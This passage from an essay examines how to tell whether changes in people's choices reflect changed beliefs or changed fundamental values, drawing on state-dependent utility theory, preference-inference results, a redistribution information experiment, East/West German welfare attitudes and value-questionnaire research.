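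We could try the same method on the woman in Leipzig by offering her a ticket that pays out if a private pension fund collapses. If her own savings are in the fund, she may pay a high price for the ticket even though she thinks a collapse is unlikely, because she would badly need the money, which is also why people buy insurance.

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed how general the problem is. Their example uses two currencies. To give it simple numbers, suppose that next month a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and that a man is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning one in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to him in both cases, he must think them equally likely. But if a yen is worth the same to him in both, a dollar is worth twice as much to him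 in the second case, so he must think that case half as likely, and his credences are 2/3 and 1/3. His choices fit both descriptions equally well. To find his credences, we first have to know what has constant value for him, which is partly a fact about his values.

They also described a solution that uses imaginary choices in which a separate chance process with known odds determines both the prize and the state of the world. We could ask each donor what she would support if such a process gave the vaccine a 0.2 chance of working. Ruth would go back to the hospice, since the vaccine would be worth only 2 to her. Sofia would stay with the vaccine, which would still be worth 6 to her. But we can't actually offer them this choice, because a vaccine's success doesn't depend on a lottery, so we have to rely on what they say they would do.

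*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a related result about programs that try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. If people may be irrational in unknown ways, any goals are compatible with any behaviour. For instance, someone who always does what best serves her goals behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goals who always does what serves them worst. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these two are about equally simple. The program therefore needs assumptions about how people reason. Later researchers have mostly looked for good assumptions instead of trying to do without them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn an agent's biases from its behaviour, with mixed results, and concluded that building in what is known about human biases would still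 help.

### Telling people the facts

Asking Ruth and Sofia what changed may not settle the question, because people don't always know. Jacobs says someone may pick up new information from experience without noticing, and then be unable to tell whether her beliefs or her preferences have changed. Someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may also attribute a change in her preferences to new circumstances, and look for facts to justify it. Sofia might then give the same explanation as Ruth and be sincerely mistaken, like the Anna who gave up pork on her doctor's advice.

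An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by giving people information and seeing what changes. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva showed randomly chosen Americans facts about income inequality and taxes, partly tailored to the person's own income, and compared their answers with those of people who had not seen the facts. The information made people much more concerned about inequality, but only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they supported. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances. Support for it doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

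The estate tax result is easy to explain with fixed fundamental values. Many people had presumably opposed the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families, and changed their minds when they learned that it didn't. The small effect on other policies is harder to interpret. It might mean that people's views on taxes and benefits don't depend on how unequal they think the country is, but Kuziemko and colleagues found that distrust of government was part of the explanation.

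Distrust of the government can keep a derived preference in place even when a relevant belief changes a lot. Suppose someone has a credence of only 0.1 that a new benefit would reduce inequality, and the tax to pay for it would cost her 5. At first she thinks inequality is mild and values reducing it at 20, so the benefit is worth 0.1 × 20 − 5 = −3 to her. She then learns that inequality is much worse than she thought, and now values reducing it at 40. The benefit is then worth 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1, so she still opposes it. If she trusted the government more and her credence were 0.5, the same information would have raised the benefit's value from 5 to 15.

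This bears on the German gap because Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured only a few beliefs. If East and West Germans differ in how well they think the state does its job, controlling for their beliefs about luck and social conditions will leave most of the gap in place, even if their fundamental values are the same. A similar experiment could test this explanation by showing East and West Germans the same evidence about how reliably private and public schemes pay out, then checking whether their answers converge. If they didn't, that would be some evidence that their values differ, though people might not believe the evidence, or a few minutes of reading might not be enough to change a belief formed over 45 years.

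### What value questionnaires measure

Psychologists measure values more directly, by asking people how important various values are to them. In the Schwartz Value Survey, for example, people rate values such as security, tradition, achievement and independence. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin define a value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, even if it doesn't last. They argue that this is justified because people know what their values are.

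On their account, values can change by an automatic or an effortful route. On the automatic route, a person's surroundings repeatedly bring a value to mind until she interprets events in terms of it. On the effortful route, something prompts her to reconsider how important a value is. They list five things that can start the process: cues in the surroundings, adapting to a new situation, identifying with a group, wanting to be consistent, and persuasion. All five were common in East Germany. A child there heard praise of socialism at school, joined a youth organisation, and saw the state provide her family's housing, nursery places and pensions.

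Bardi and Goodwin cite research in eastern Europe that fits this account. A few years after communism ended, its effects on values were clear among teachers but much weaker among students. They note that such comparisons between generations don't show that any individual's values have changed. In a study that followed Australians for two years, those who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, while age made little difference.

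They also expect people to care less about values they have no chance of pursuing, except for security, which people value more when they lack it. Finnish students and schoolchildren, for example, rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the same thing happened to East Germans who lost their jobs after reunification, they may have favoured state provision because they had become less secure rather than because of what they had learned to value under communism.

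Ratings can be stable in their average or in how people rank. If every East German had rated security one point higher in 1997 than in 1990, the average would have risen, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings would be 1, because everyone would have kept the same place relative to the others. If half had gone up by a point and half had gone down, the average would be unchanged but the correlation would be lower. In the German panel, the gap on provision for the unemployed stayed almost constant between 2002 and 2017 among people who answered throughout, but some of them could have changed their minds in opposite directions.

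Bardi and Goodwin add that a low correlation may only mean that the questionnaire is unreliable. The correlation we observe is roughly the true one multiplied by the measure's reliability. Suppose two values are equally stable, with a true correlation of 0.9 over ten years, but the questions about one have a reliability of 0.8 and those about the other 0.5. We would observe correlations of 0.72 and 0.45, and might wrongly conclude that people had changed much more in the second value. In the Schwartz survey, questions about tradition tend to be less reliable than those about concern for all people and nature, so tradition may look less stable than it is.

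We can't tell from these ratings whether a value is fundamental, just as we couldn't from the new mothers' ratings of security. Suppose a man who wants wealth only for what it buys gets a secure income and then rates wealth lower. That would count as a value change by Bardi and Goodwin's definition. An earlier questionnaire by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach listed "terminal" and "instrumental" values separately, but Rokeach sorted them himself, counting goals such as equality as terminal and ways of behaving such as honesty as instrumental. His lists therefore don't show whether a particular person values honesty for itself, or equality because it wins votes.

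Some changes in ratings also do not reflect a change in fundamental values. Bardi and Goodwin describe a study in which Chinese people fluent in English rated individualistic values as more important when the questionnaire was in English than when it was in Chinese. Switching languages does not give people new fundamental values, so the language probably brought different situations to mind, and people rated the values with those situations in view. Ratings can therefore change while fundamental values stay fixed. They could also stay the same when a person comes to value as an end something they had valued only as a means.

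An interviewer could find out more by asking the woman in Leipzig whether she would still want the state to provide pensions if a private fund were certain to pay everyone the same amount at the same cost. If she said no, her preference would be derived from her wish for security and her doubts about private funds. If she said yes, the interviewer would still have to ask why, since she might be relying on another belief, such as that people who depend on a common scheme treat each other better. She might also not know, because nobody has ever offered her such a fund.
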